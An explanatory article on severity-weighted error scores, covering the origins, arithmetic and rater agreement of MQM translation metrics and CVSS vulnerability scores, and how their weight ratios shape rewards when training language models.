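# Severity Weights for Errors and What They Train Models to Do

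## How a severity-weighted score works

A severity-weighted score is a single number that measures the quality of a piece of work. Evaluators compute it from a list of errors, assigning more penalty points to grave errors than to slight ones. Translation agencies grade texts this way. Software security teams, online platforms and safety regulators sort problems into similar levels of seriousness. AI developers now use such scores to train language models as well as to test them. The calculation is simple, but whoever designs the score must first judge how many slight errors are as bad as one grave one.

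### From a list of errors to a number

A well-documented example from the translation industry is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts. An evaluator compares the translation with the original and marks each error, noting its type, such as accuracy or style, and its severity. There are usually four severity levels. "Neutral" covers matters of taste for which the translator deserves no penalty. A minor error has a limited effect on the text's usability or clarity. A major error seriously damages understanding, for instance by changing the meaning. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or exposes someone to serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

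Each level has a fixed number of points, by default 0, 1, 5 and 25. The evaluator, or more often a piece of software, multiplies the number of errors at each level by the points for that level, adds up the products and divides by the length of the text:

penalty per word = (minor errors × 1 + major errors × 5 + critical errors × 25) ÷ number of words

Subtracting the result from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives a score out of 100.

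An online MQM tutorial, *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), works through an example with ten minor errors and two major ones. The minor errors add ten penalty points. The major errors belong to an error type that the project manager has decided to count double, so they add 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. The total is 30 points, which would give a 1,000-word sample a score of 97. Because of the doubling, each of those major errors counts as much as ten minor ones, even though the published scale still lists weights of 1 and 5.

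Rating severity takes judgement, and Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists disagree about it, and even about where an error begins and ends. Under the default points, moving an error one level between minor and critical changes its penalty by a factor of five.

The evaluator can be software instead of a person. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of definitions, distinguishes manual from automated annotation and uses "issue" only for a possible error that software has flagged and no human has yet checked. WMT25, the 2025 edition of the main machine translation conference, ran a contest in which systems had to find the errors in a translation and label each one major or minor. Language models can also do this when given the MQM guidelines, and *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes their procedure as largely a copy of the human one. Automatic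 marking makes these scores practical for training, since a training run needs far more of them than a panel of translators could supply.

Dividing by length makes a leaflet and a manual comparable only if readers' tolerance for errors grows in proportion to length, which it may not. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. Simple division would then allow seven such errors in seven pages, but the same evaluators wanted to fail the longer text at three or four. Division can also penalize very short texts too heavily, because one slip in two lines produces a very high error rate. The European Parliament, which computes a "Quality Mark" for translations from the same kind of sum, treats any sample under 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500.

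### Two texts, two exchange rates

A *severity tier* is a named level of seriousness assigned to an error, such as minor, major or critical. A tier's *severity weight* is the fixed number of penalty points for each error in that tier. An *exchange rate* is the ratio of two severity weights, which gives the number of lower-tier errors that count as much as one higher-tier error. An *additive score* is the sum of all errors, or checklist items, each multiplied by its weight.

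Suppose we have two translations of the same instructions. Text A has six minor errors, all of them clumsy phrases. Text B reads smoothly but leaves out the word "not" in one sentence, which is a major error. The texts are equally long, so the one with fewer penalty points scores better.

| | Errors | Penalty at 1:5 | Penalty at 1:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | six minor | 6 | 6 |
| Text B | one major | 5 | 10 |
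| Better score | | Text B | Text A |

The text with the missing "not" ranks higher at an exchange rate of five and lower at ten, although the texts and the evaluator's marks are the same in both columns. The ranking reverses at a major weight of six, where the two scores are equal. This is the *break-even weight* for this pair.

Both rates come from translation evaluation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large Google study of machine translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) kept the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. The MQM standard recommended 10 at the time, but they settled on 5.

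Raising the major weight further would keep Text A ahead of Text B, but enough minor errors could still outweigh a major one. At a weight of 1,000, a text with one major error still beats a text with 1,001 minor ones. Every additive score with finite weights permits this kind of *compensation*, in which good performance on lesser items makes up for a serious failure. Some organisations find that unacceptable for the most severe errors and add a separate rule. Lommel and colleagues note that in many quality systems a single critical error fails the text automatically, whatever its total score.

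### Ratios and scale

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change how outputs of the same kind rank. If both weights in the 1:5 column are multiplied by twenty, Text A loses 120 points and Text B loses 100, so B still ranks higher. Changing the ratio between the weights can reverse the order, as the table shows.

Adding the same amount to every weight, unlike multiplying, changes the ratio between them. On the 1:10 scale, Text A beats Text B with 6 penalty points to 10. Adding five to each weight makes the scale 6:15, which gives Text A 36 points and Text B 15, so Text B now wins. A designer who raises all the penalties a bit may therefore change the ratio without meaning to.

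A scheme with three penalised tiers has two independent exchange rates. In a 1:5:25 scheme, five minor errors equal one major error and five major errors equal one critical error, so one critical error equals 25 minor ones. The neutral tier has a weight of zero, so no number of neutral remarks adds up to one minor error.

The scale of the weights does matter when the score is compared with a fixed threshold. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, a translation passes if it has no more than ten penalty points per 1,000 words, which allows ten minor errors or two major ones. Doubling all the weights without changing the threshold reduces the allowance to five minor errors or one major one. The translations keep the same ranking, but many that passed now fail.

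### Reporting, choosing and training

The oldest use of these scores is reporting. A client compares the score with a pass mark to judge whether a translation is good enough. The client and the agency set the pass mark to suit the job. Lommel and colleagues imagine a buyer of legal translation who accepts five penalty points per 1,000 words, and a buyer of user-to-user technical help who accepts 28. They also describe how agencies stretch the scale to make it easier to read, turning a raw 98.44 into 88.3 against a pass mark of 85. Stretching the scale doesn't change the exchange rate. The severity of an error also depends on the job. *Preliminary Stage*, another page of the MQM tutorial, points out that an error may be critical in one project and minor in another, and concludes that no universal metric exists. When the score is used for reporting, a poor exchange rate does limited damage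 because anyone who doubts the score can read the list of errors.

Researchers and buyers also use the scores to choose between systems. Freitag and colleagues compared ten sets of translations, some human and the rest machine, in each of two language pairs. They scored every segment (roughly a sentence), averaged the scores for each system and ranked the systems by the average. *REBEAL* (2026) still uses their weights to compare human reference translations with the machine systems entered in the 2022 to 2024 rounds of the conference. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the organisers of the 2025 round still had professional annotators apply MQM for two language pairs. Badly chosen weights do more harm here than in a report, because they may lead someone to choose the wrong system. But they don't affect the translations themselves, which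 already exist when the scoring begins.

Training removes that limit. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, produces one or more outputs in response to a prompt. A program, or a second model acting as judge, gives each output a number called the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new outputs. Nobody shows the model a correct answer or explains the reward. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward for a language model is usually a single number for the whole response.

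The method can only score outputs that the policy produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for reproducing one line from a film and gave no reward for near misses. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line eventually learned it, and a smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did. Penalties presumably have the same weakness, since a grave error that rarely appears in the sampled outputs is rarely penalized, however large its weight.

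A developer can turn a severity-weighted score into a reward just by putting a minus sign in front of it, so that Text A earns −6 and Text B, at the 1:5 rate, earns −5. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained translation models by giving each word a value based on the severity tier of the error it belonged to. They wrote that finding suitable values for the tiers "is not straightforward".

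In principle, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists this "positive linear scaling" among the changes to a reward that make no difference to what an agent should do. In practice, developers rarely maximise the reward alone. As Lambert explains, they commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the policy keeps its general abilities. Doubling all the rewards then has the same effect as halving the drift penalty. The relative weights of the errors stay the same, but training pushes the policy harder towards high reward.

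Some algorithms cancel the scale of the rewards before it reaches the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes several outputs for the same prompt and centres and rescales their rewards within that group, as *SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. In its common form, it subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the group contains Text A, Text B and a third text with no errors. At 1:5, the rewards are 0 for the clean text, −6 for A and −5 for B, which become about +1.40, −0.89 and −0.51 after rescaling. Weights of 20 and 100 would give the same three figures. At 1:10, they are +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14. Both rates favour the clean text, but training discourages Text A most at the first rate, while at the second Text A is close to neutral and training most discourages Text B, with its missing "not". Unlike a ranking,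 training uses the distances between scores as well as their order.

When a model can't produce an error-free text, the ratio between the weights affects which errors it learns to make. Suppose that a change in a translation model's habits, such as a freer style, would remove six minor errors from a typical page and introduce one major error. At 1:5, that change raises the reward by one point, and training will tend to reinforce it. At 1:10, it lowers the reward by four, and training will tend to suppress it. Freitag and colleagues chose five because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished between systems, which is a sensible reason for a weight in an evaluation. They were not asking how many awkward phrases are as bad for a reader as one reversed instruction. A developer who reuses the weight in a reward effectively sets that number at five, and the model may learn to trade one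 kind of error for the other at that rate. It remains to be seen whether trained models make such trades, and how much that depends on the weights and how much on adding the errors into a single score.

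## Translation quality and the MQM weights

The weights of 1 and 5 in the examples above come from a line of translation scorecards that began in the 1990s. In MQM's first formula, a major error counted as much as five minor ones. A later version of the standard raised this to ten, and the current default is five again. The people who set these figures did not always give a reason, and the reasons they gave have little in common.

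### From marked errors to a verdict

An MQM evaluation begins with the project manager choosing the error types that matter for the job. The current version of the framework groups error types under seven broad categories. One of them, accuracy, contains mistranslation, omission and addition. Mistranslation includes finer types such as the false friend, a word that resembles one in the other language but means something different. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, their 2013 description of the framework, Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit expected most users to pick no more than twelve of the 108 types then available. The manager can also give some types extra weight, for instance accuracy in a contract or style in an advertisement.

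The evaluator then marks the errors, and software converts them into penalty points per 1,000 words using the default weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25. The translation passes if this rate stays within a limit the client agreed to in advance. The word count is usually that of the source text.

Lommel and colleagues (2024) suggest finding that limit by asking how many minor errors would be acceptable in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. In their example the answers are ten and two, which fit the default weights exactly. Another client might accept ten minor errors but only one major error. For that client, one major error is as bad as ten minor ones, so some texts the client wants to reject would pass under the default weights. The two questions can therefore reveal the ratio between a client's weights as well as the pass mark, although the paper uses them only for the pass mark.

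The same paper sets out three ways of turning the penalty into a score. The first two are the raw score out of 100 and the calibrated score, which stretches the scale around the pass mark:

calibrated score = 100 − penalty per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ acceptable penalty

With a pass mark of 85, a translation that uses up its whole allowance scores exactly 85, however large or small the allowance is.

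The third model is non-linear and corrects for length. Like the large buyer, the quality specialists whom Lommel and colleagues surveyed tolerated fewer errors per page in longer texts. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have already met several errors become more alert to the next one. The model fits a logarithmic curve to the specialists' answers and is meant for samples longer than about 5,000 words. For samples of a page or less, they recommend the sampling statistics that factories use, which estimate the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a batch but do not give a quality score.

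### Where the default weights came from

Two industry scorecards preceded MQM. The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA) developed the LISA QA Model in the 1990s for software and its documentation, and SAE International released SAE J2450 in 2001 for car service manuals. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014) describes how they worked. The LISA model listed 25 error types and SAE J2450 listed seven. Both ranked errors by severity, so that misspelling "receive" mattered less than leaving "not" out of a critical instruction. Clients then set a threshold, such as a score of 99%.

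Translation companies used both scorecards well outside their original fields and altered them so freely that a translation scoring 99% on one version might score 93% on another. The 2014 paper also reports that scorecards written for a single project often spread through an organisation and survived on "institutional inertia", even when they had problems. LISA had based its model on the best practices of prominent translation companies. It closed in 2011, and by 2014 there was no official public copy of the model, so the reasoning behind its numbers is hard to recover.

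The 2013 MQM formula took its default weights from LISA, an association that no longer exists: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. Lommel and colleagues offered no argument for these weights and called it unresolved "whether these particular severity multipliers are valid in general". When Freitag and colleagues summarised the MQM standard in 2021, it recommended 1, 10 and 100, and they mentioned no reason. The present default was in place by 2024.

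| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Reason for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MQM formula (2013), from LISA | 1 | 5 | 10 | None; validity left open |
| MQM standard as summarised in 2021 | 1 | 10 | 100 | None in the summary |
| Freitag and colleagues (2021) | 1 | 5 | no such tier | Stable rankings that separate systems |
| Present MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 | Risk rises exponentially with severity |

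The reason for the present default is that each severity tier brings a steep increase in risk and impact, so the multipliers should rise exponentially. This supports multiplying by the same factor at every step, unlike LISA's weights, where a critical error counts only twice as much as a major one. But it would support weights of 1, 10 and 100 just as well, so it doesn't justify a factor of five in particular.

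The definition of a critical error, the top tier, has changed too. In 2013 it was an error that made a portion of the text unfit for its purpose. Under the 2024 definition, it must make the entire content unfit or pose a risk of serious harm. Some of the increase in weight from 10 to 25 may therefore reflect a more serious kind of error.

An appendix to the 2024 paper describes a more empirical method. One organisation's evaluators had been marking errors for years but accepting or rejecting each translation on overall impression. They had rejected some texts with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty. The organisation worked out the average number of errors at the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable translations, then tried several sets of weights to find the one that best matched that boundary. It tested the chosen weights on live jobs by asking evaluators whether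 they agreed with the scores. Weights set this way at least reflect somebody's judgement of what is acceptable, including its faults. Another organisation with different texts would have to repeat the exercise.

### The weights behind the WMT rankings

The weights best known to machine translation researchers come from the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues. Since then, MQM has been the standard human measure in the WMT competition for automatic metrics, the programs that score translations.

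Freitag and colleagues chose a weight of 5 for major errors by resampling, which generally means drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the result. They checked how stable the ranking of systems was at each weight they tried, and 5 gave the best combination of stability and ability to tell systems apart.

This result has no direct connection with harm to readers, and it also depends on the data. Major errors made up 12% of all errors in the English-to-German translations and 47% in the Chinese-to-English ones. If later systems make fewer major errors, a different weight might give the steadiest ranking, even though a translation that reverses an instruction would be as dangerous to its reader as before.

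In one of several other departures from the standard, the study gave minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, a weight of only 0.1. Freitag and colleagues reasoned that these errors don't change the meaning and that software can easily correct them, so they should matter mainly when two systems are otherwise equal. A punctuation error that does change the meaning, such as the missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma", still gets the full five-point penalty. Punctuation accounted for a fifth of the errors in English to German but less than 2% of the machine systems' penalty points. Based on the study's own category totals, the leading machine system would have lost first place if the weight had been 1.

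At the other extreme, if a segment was too garbled to identify individual errors, evaluators marked a single "non-translation" error worth 25 points. In any other segment, they could mark at most five errors, choosing the most severe. This limit was meant to stop long segments from dominating the score, but it also meant that a sixth major error added nothing to the 25 points from the first five. WMT has since relaxed the limit. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes Google's scoring systems, MQM scores from the most recent years have no upper bound.

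Freitag and colleagues also dropped the critical tier, because what counts as critical often depends on how the text will be used, and they expected evaluators to disagree about where major ends and critical begins. This simplification is reasonable for a general ranking of systems, but it gives a wrong currency in a contract the same weight as a misleading detail in a film review. Five clumsy phrases together carry as much weight as either error.

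### How far evaluators agree

The weights apply only after a rater has found an error and chosen its severity tier, and raters differ widely on both. In the 2021 study, six professionals rated the Chinese-to-English translations, each scoring a similar share of every system's output. The strictest rater gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment, and the most lenient gave 3.50.

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had annotators repeat the same MQM work after two months. The same person marked an overlapping error in only 29% of cases, and gave it the same severity in 17%. So even where a person's two sets of marks overlapped, the severity differed about four times in ten, with only two levels to choose from.

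The number of errors varied even more. An earlier group of MQM annotators had marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment in these translations, while the new group marked 0.53. Both groups rated about two thirds of their errors minor, but the average penalty was 7.1 points for the earlier group and 1.2 for the new one. The two groups still put 95% of the pairs of systems in the same order. An annotator who marks few errors, or rates them harshly, tends to do so for every system, so the effect can largely cancel out when systems are compared, but not when a client compares one translation's score with a fixed pass mark.

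Lommel and colleagues consider such disagreement inherent in language, because a text can be read in more than one way. They cite earlier work suggesting that a reliable rating needs more than 200 sentences, and they consider automatic scores for single sentences meaningless.

That last judgement now looks too strong. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three expert linguists independently mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. They measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of one expert's errors that a second expert also found with the share of the second expert's marks that the first confirms. The experts scored 45.5 against each other, while a system that merges the findings of three language models scored 52.1 against the same experts. The system found 82% of the severe errors that an expert had marked, compared with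 65% for a second expert, and cost about a twentieth as much. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports similarly low agreement between people, at most 51 on the same scale, in MQM data from 2023, but there the human annotators agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them.

Automatic evaluators can also be biased in how they rate severity. In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) tested a widely used evaluator, running on GPT-4o, on a balanced set of major and minor errors. The evaluator labelled 64% of them major and 19% minor. Under the usual weights, a minor error labelled major receives five times the penalty it should.

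Popov and colleagues' experts rated errors on five levels of severity, and converting these to MQM shows how much an error's weight depends on where a tier begins. Levels 2 and 3 become minor, levels 4 and 5 become major, and level 1 is dropped. An error at level 3 therefore has the same weight as one at level 2, and an error at level 4 has five times that weight.

Agreement on the gravest errors is a separate problem, and it matters for any scheme that gives them a large weight. The organisers of a 2021 WMT task asked three professional translators to check each of 10,000 translations for critical errors in each of four target languages, and found low agreement. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, tried again with a fuller definition, in which a critical error departs drastically from the original meaning and may have consequences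 for health, safety, legal standing, reputation, religion or money. They cite a Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

Their taxonomy has seven categories. Five come from the 2021 task:

- toxic language that the translation adds, removes or changes
- risks to health or safety
- names of people, places and organisations
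- negation or sentiment
- numbers, dates, times and units

Al Sharou and Specia added two categories of critical error, one for wrong instructions and one for other critical changes of meaning. Three translators per language then checked machine translations of 100 English sentences into Chinese, Italian and Arabic. Their agreement was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa for whether a sentence contained any critical error was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. It fell to 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42 for the category of the error.

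These figures suggest that people can recognise critical errors fairly consistently when they have a list of concrete consequences to check against, which weakens the case for dropping the tier. However, the sample was small, Al Sharou and Specia had picked half of the sentences for features likely to confuse a machine, and they suspected that two of the Chinese annotators had worked together. Training seems to have helped. For Italian, kappa was 0.91 between the annotator who attended the training and one who had asked for clarification, but 0.65 to 0.70 in the pairs that included an annotator who had only the written guidelines.

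### Letting the annotator set the score

Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA), which needs no fixed weights. Annotators highlight each error and label it minor or major, without naming its type. They then score the whole segment on a slider from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (a perfect translation). Marking the errors first prepares them for the overall judgement.

The proposal responds to several weaknesses of adding up error points of 1 and 5. The sum grows with the length of the segment, so writing the same flawed passage twice doubles the penalty. One grammatical mistake can also affect two separate words, and an annotator who marks both counts it twice. With a slider, the annotator can allow for this, and can also give a very low score for a single disastrous error, however smooth the rest of the segment is. In one of the paper's examples, a translation that turns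 chard into lard and collards into cabbages scores 17, while another that only omits a speaker's label scores 86.

In a test on English-to-German translations from 2023, ESA agreed with the earlier WMT ranking as closely as a fresh round of MQM did. The typical ESA annotator took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and did not have to be an MQM specialist. Kocmi and colleagues also calculated scores from the ESA error marks alone, counting 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. These scores matched the earlier ranking less well than the annotators' own scores did.

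Because each ESA annotator both marks errors and gives a final score, Kocmi and colleagues could test which ratio of minor to major error weights best matched the scores. The correlation was highest at 1 to 4.8. This is the closest the translation literature comes to independent support for a weight of five, but the annotators' training may have influenced it. In the compulsory tutorial, they learned to give 80 to a short sentence with one minor error, a loss of 20 points, and to give 20 and 5 to two similar sentences with a major error, losses of 80 and 95. They had therefore seen major errors penalised 4 to 4.75 times as heavily as minor ones before they began annotating. The result also comes from a single language pair, and it describes annotators' impressions of quality, which may differ from the harm an error does.

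ESA still involves weighing errors of different severity against each other, but annotators do this in their heads. The weighting can vary from one annotator or text to the next, and a user who disagrees with it can't recalculate the scores with different weights, as they could with MQM.

Cheaper annotation may also miss errors. Popov and colleagues found that WMT annotators using ESA had marked only 12% of the errors that the study's experts found in the same translations, and 27% of the severe ones. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports 21% in a similar comparison, but another group using ESA in that study found 52%, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the annotators and their working conditions.

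Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tried to improve consistency by showing annotators several translations of the same document side by side. With three translations on screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. A 17-point gap is still almost a full step on the five-step quality scale in their instructions. Showing a stronger translation alongside the others also had a very small but consistent effect on the others' scores.

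WMT introduced ESA in 2024. In 2025, its annotators used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for only two. WMT (2026) announced side-by-side evaluation as one of that year's largest changes, and the WMT page for the automatic evaluation task lists contrastive ESA as the source of its reference scores. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the released annotations, counts 561,481 errors across 48 systems, 49% of them major and 51% minor. Because the data still includes these severity labels, anyone can apply weights of 1 to minor errors and 5 to major ones, and major errors would then supply about 83% of the penalty points.

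## Software vulnerabilities and the CVSS formula

Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and the answers determine a score from 0 to 10. The score then determines the severity tier: Low up to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9, High up to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0. MQM works in the opposite order, with the evaluator choosing a severity tier for an error and the tier determining the points.

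Organisations use the score mainly to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Sophos, a security company, cites research in which the median organisation could fix only 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003, and FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, has maintained it since 2005. Version 3.1 came out in 2019 and 4.0 in November 2023.

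### Two flaws under version 3.1

CVSS version 3.1 has eight basic questions. Four are about how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three are about damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the damage spreads past the security boundary of the faulty component.

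The specification from FIRST gives each answer a constant. A total loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts 0.56, a partial loss 0.22 and no loss 0. If the damage stays within the boundary, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

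The score can't exceed 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit. If the damage crosses the boundary, the formula is more complicated and includes a term raised to the fifteenth power.

Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server, with no password and no help from a user. Another is just as easy to exploit but reveals only a little information, such as the version of a program the server runs. Both have an exploitability score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The impact score is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 for the takeover and 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41 for the leak.

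| | Full takeover | Small leak |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 1.41 |
| Base score | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Tier | Critical | Medium |

When these scores are added up, two small leaks total 10.6 points and outweigh the takeover, though few administrators would choose to hide two version numbers rather than prevent a takeover. One takeover counts as much as about 1.85 leaks, whereas under MQM's default weights a critical error counts as much as 25 minor ones.

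The rate is so low because each flaw gets the full 3.89 points for being easy to exploit, whatever damage it does. Those points make up almost three quarters of the leak's score. If only impact counted, one takeover would equal about four leaks.

The highest CVSS score is 10 and the lowest above zero is 1.6, so the most severe flaw counts 6.25 times as much as the mildest. A score of 1.6 describes a flaw that leaks a little data to an attacker who has physical access to the machine and administrator rights, prepares the attack carefully and gets a user's help. If the scores are added, seven such flaws total 11.2 points, more than the most severe single flaw.

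Even within a single flaw, CVSS doesn't simply add up the damage. An easy remote attack that causes only a total loss of confidentiality scores 7.5. Adding a total loss of integrity raises the score to 9.1, and adding a total loss of availability raises it to 9.8. Three separate flaws that each cause one of these losses would have scores totaling 22.5.

The specification describes the scores as showing how severe a vulnerability is relative to others, so none of this is a mistake in it. Problems arise when people treat the scores as quantities and add them up. A security team judged by how many CVSS points it removed would do better to fix two leaks than one takeover, particularly if the leaks were quicker to fix. A developer who rewarded a bug-finding model with the total score of its discoveries would give it the same incentive.

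### Where the constants came from

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes how the CVSS committee developed the formula in 2014 and 2015. Members took a set of real vulnerabilities, answered the questions for each one and sorted the resulting combinations of answers into five levels of severity. A team of mathematicians then looked for an equation that would put each combination in the right score range. There were only four ranges above zero for the five levels, so the mathematicians could choose which neighbouring range best suited the two middle levels.

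The committee couldn't find an equation that matched every expert rating, so it accepted errors of up to half a point. In FIRST's own example, a flaw that the experts considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, which could put it in the official Medium or Critical tier. Changing a constant to correct the score for one combination tended to increase the errors in others. Mell and colleagues add that the committee didn't publish enough information for anyone else to repeat its work.

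The constants are a poor guide to how many small leaks would be as bad as a takeover, because the committee never asked experts that question. It asked them which severity level a flaw belonged to, and another equation could have sorted the same flaws into the same levels with quite different distances between the levels.

### Ranked groups in version 4.0

Version 4.0 drops the equation. It has eleven basic questions, and it replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the faulty system and to other systems. The basic questions and the optional ones about current threats and the user's circumstances allow about 15 million combinations of answers.

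FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how the committee scored combinations of metric values. It first sorted the combinations into 270 groups of roughly similar severity. Experts then compared examples from different groups and judged which was worse. The committee ran these judgments through Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players from their match results, counting the more severe group as the winner of each comparison.

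A gap in Elo points has a definite meaning, unlike a gap in version 3.1 scores. It predicts how often an expert would judge one group more severe than the other. But this measures how reliably experts agree on the order, not how much more harm one group does. Almost everyone would agree that losing 1,000 customer records is worse than losing 900, even though the difference in harm is small.

To keep the familiar tiers, the committee asked its more than 30 members to mark where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin in the ranking. Five did, and the committee averaged their answers. It then fitted the groups into the scores available within each tier, treating each tier as a separate scoring system. A half-point gap between two High flaws therefore may not mean the same as a half-point gap between two Critical ones.

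The final step separates flaws within a group. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification, a table gives a score for the worst combination in each group, and milder combinations lose a fraction of the gap between that score and the next group's. Suppose the next group down on one aspect of severity, such as ease of access, scores a full point lower, and a flaw lies halfway between the worst and mildest cases in its own group on that aspect. The deduction for that aspect is half a point. The calculator averages the deductions across aspects and subtracts the result from the table score.

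With these adjustments, almost any change in an answer changes the score, although the experts never compared such fine distinctions. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, leaves the numbers out of its own implementation. Its decision tables map the groups of answers directly to a severity tier, so users have no scores to add up.

### How closely the scores match expert judgement

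Mell and colleagues tested the version 3 equation on 66 combinations of answers, which covered 90% of the vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had scored under version 3.1 by January 2021. Twelve members of the CVSS committee ranked the combinations by comparing them in pairs, judging one equal to, more severe than or much more severe than the other. They were supposed to rely on their own opinion and ignore the existing scores. Each member took three and a half hours on average.

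The researchers merged the twelve rankings by vote, which produced 16 levels of severity. They then looked for the scores closest to CVSS that fitted this ranking. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations was in the wrong tier, with an official score of 6.8 instead of the 7.2 implied by the experts' ranking.

This is good evidence that the equation reproduces the committee's collective view of common flaws, but weaker evidence that the view is correct, since the experts were judging a system they maintain. Individual experts also differed more than the merged result suggests. Any two disagreed on 22.5% of pairs on average, and on 14.4% they put the two flaws in opposite orders. The test left out the other 2,430 combinations with a score above zero.

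The experts also did not rate how many times worse one flaw was than another. Mell and colleagues agree with critics that the arithmetic inside the equation is mostly invalid. They defend the equation only as a black box for ranking vulnerabilities.

Even with a perfect formula, a CVSS score depends on the answers analysts enter. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work, with an average of six and a half years' experience. Each participant scored four flaws from one of two sets. The researchers chose common types of flaw but concentrated on questions that experienced analysts had called difficult, so the results don't describe CVSS ratings in general.

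Participants had the most trouble with Scope, which records whether damage spreads beyond the security boundary. On each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants said that the damage stayed within the boundary and 40% said that it spread. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion gets you 10 coin tosses.

Participants also disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs in visitors' browsers. The official guidance counts visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

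Disagreements between analysts can move a flaw into another severity tier. Suppose a cross-site scripting flaw is easy to exploit remotely, requires no account and causes a small loss of confidentiality and integrity. It scores 5.4 (Medium) if the analyst decides that a user must take part and that the damage stays within the security boundary. If the analyst decides that no user is needed and that the damage crosses the boundary, it scores 7.2 (High).

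Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Of the 59, 68% changed the severity tier of at least one repeated flaw, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changed tier. Experience made no measurable difference to how often participants gave the officially correct answers in the main survey. Consulting the documentation did help, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

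The survey also included weaknesses that cause no damage by themselves. One was a server that announces which software it runs, much like the small leak above. By the official definition, a weakness that does no damage should score 0, but only 9% of participants scored it 0, and Medium was the most common tier. One participant objected that a zero wouldn't represent the problem's severity. The formula doesn't allow a small nonzero score here, because the lowest score above zero for a flaw this easy to exploit remotely is 5.3.

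### Severity and the chance of an attack

Jonathan Spring, a co-author of the NIST report, is also one of the system's best-known critics. In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), he and four colleagues argued that the formula turns ordered categories into numbers without justification. "Low" and "high" attack complexity have an order, but the specification does not justify giving them the values 0.77 and 0.44, or combining those values with a number for lost confidentiality. They also objected that organisations use the base score to measure risk, although it does not account for where the software runs. A flaw that is a nuisance in an office printer may endanger life in a medical device.

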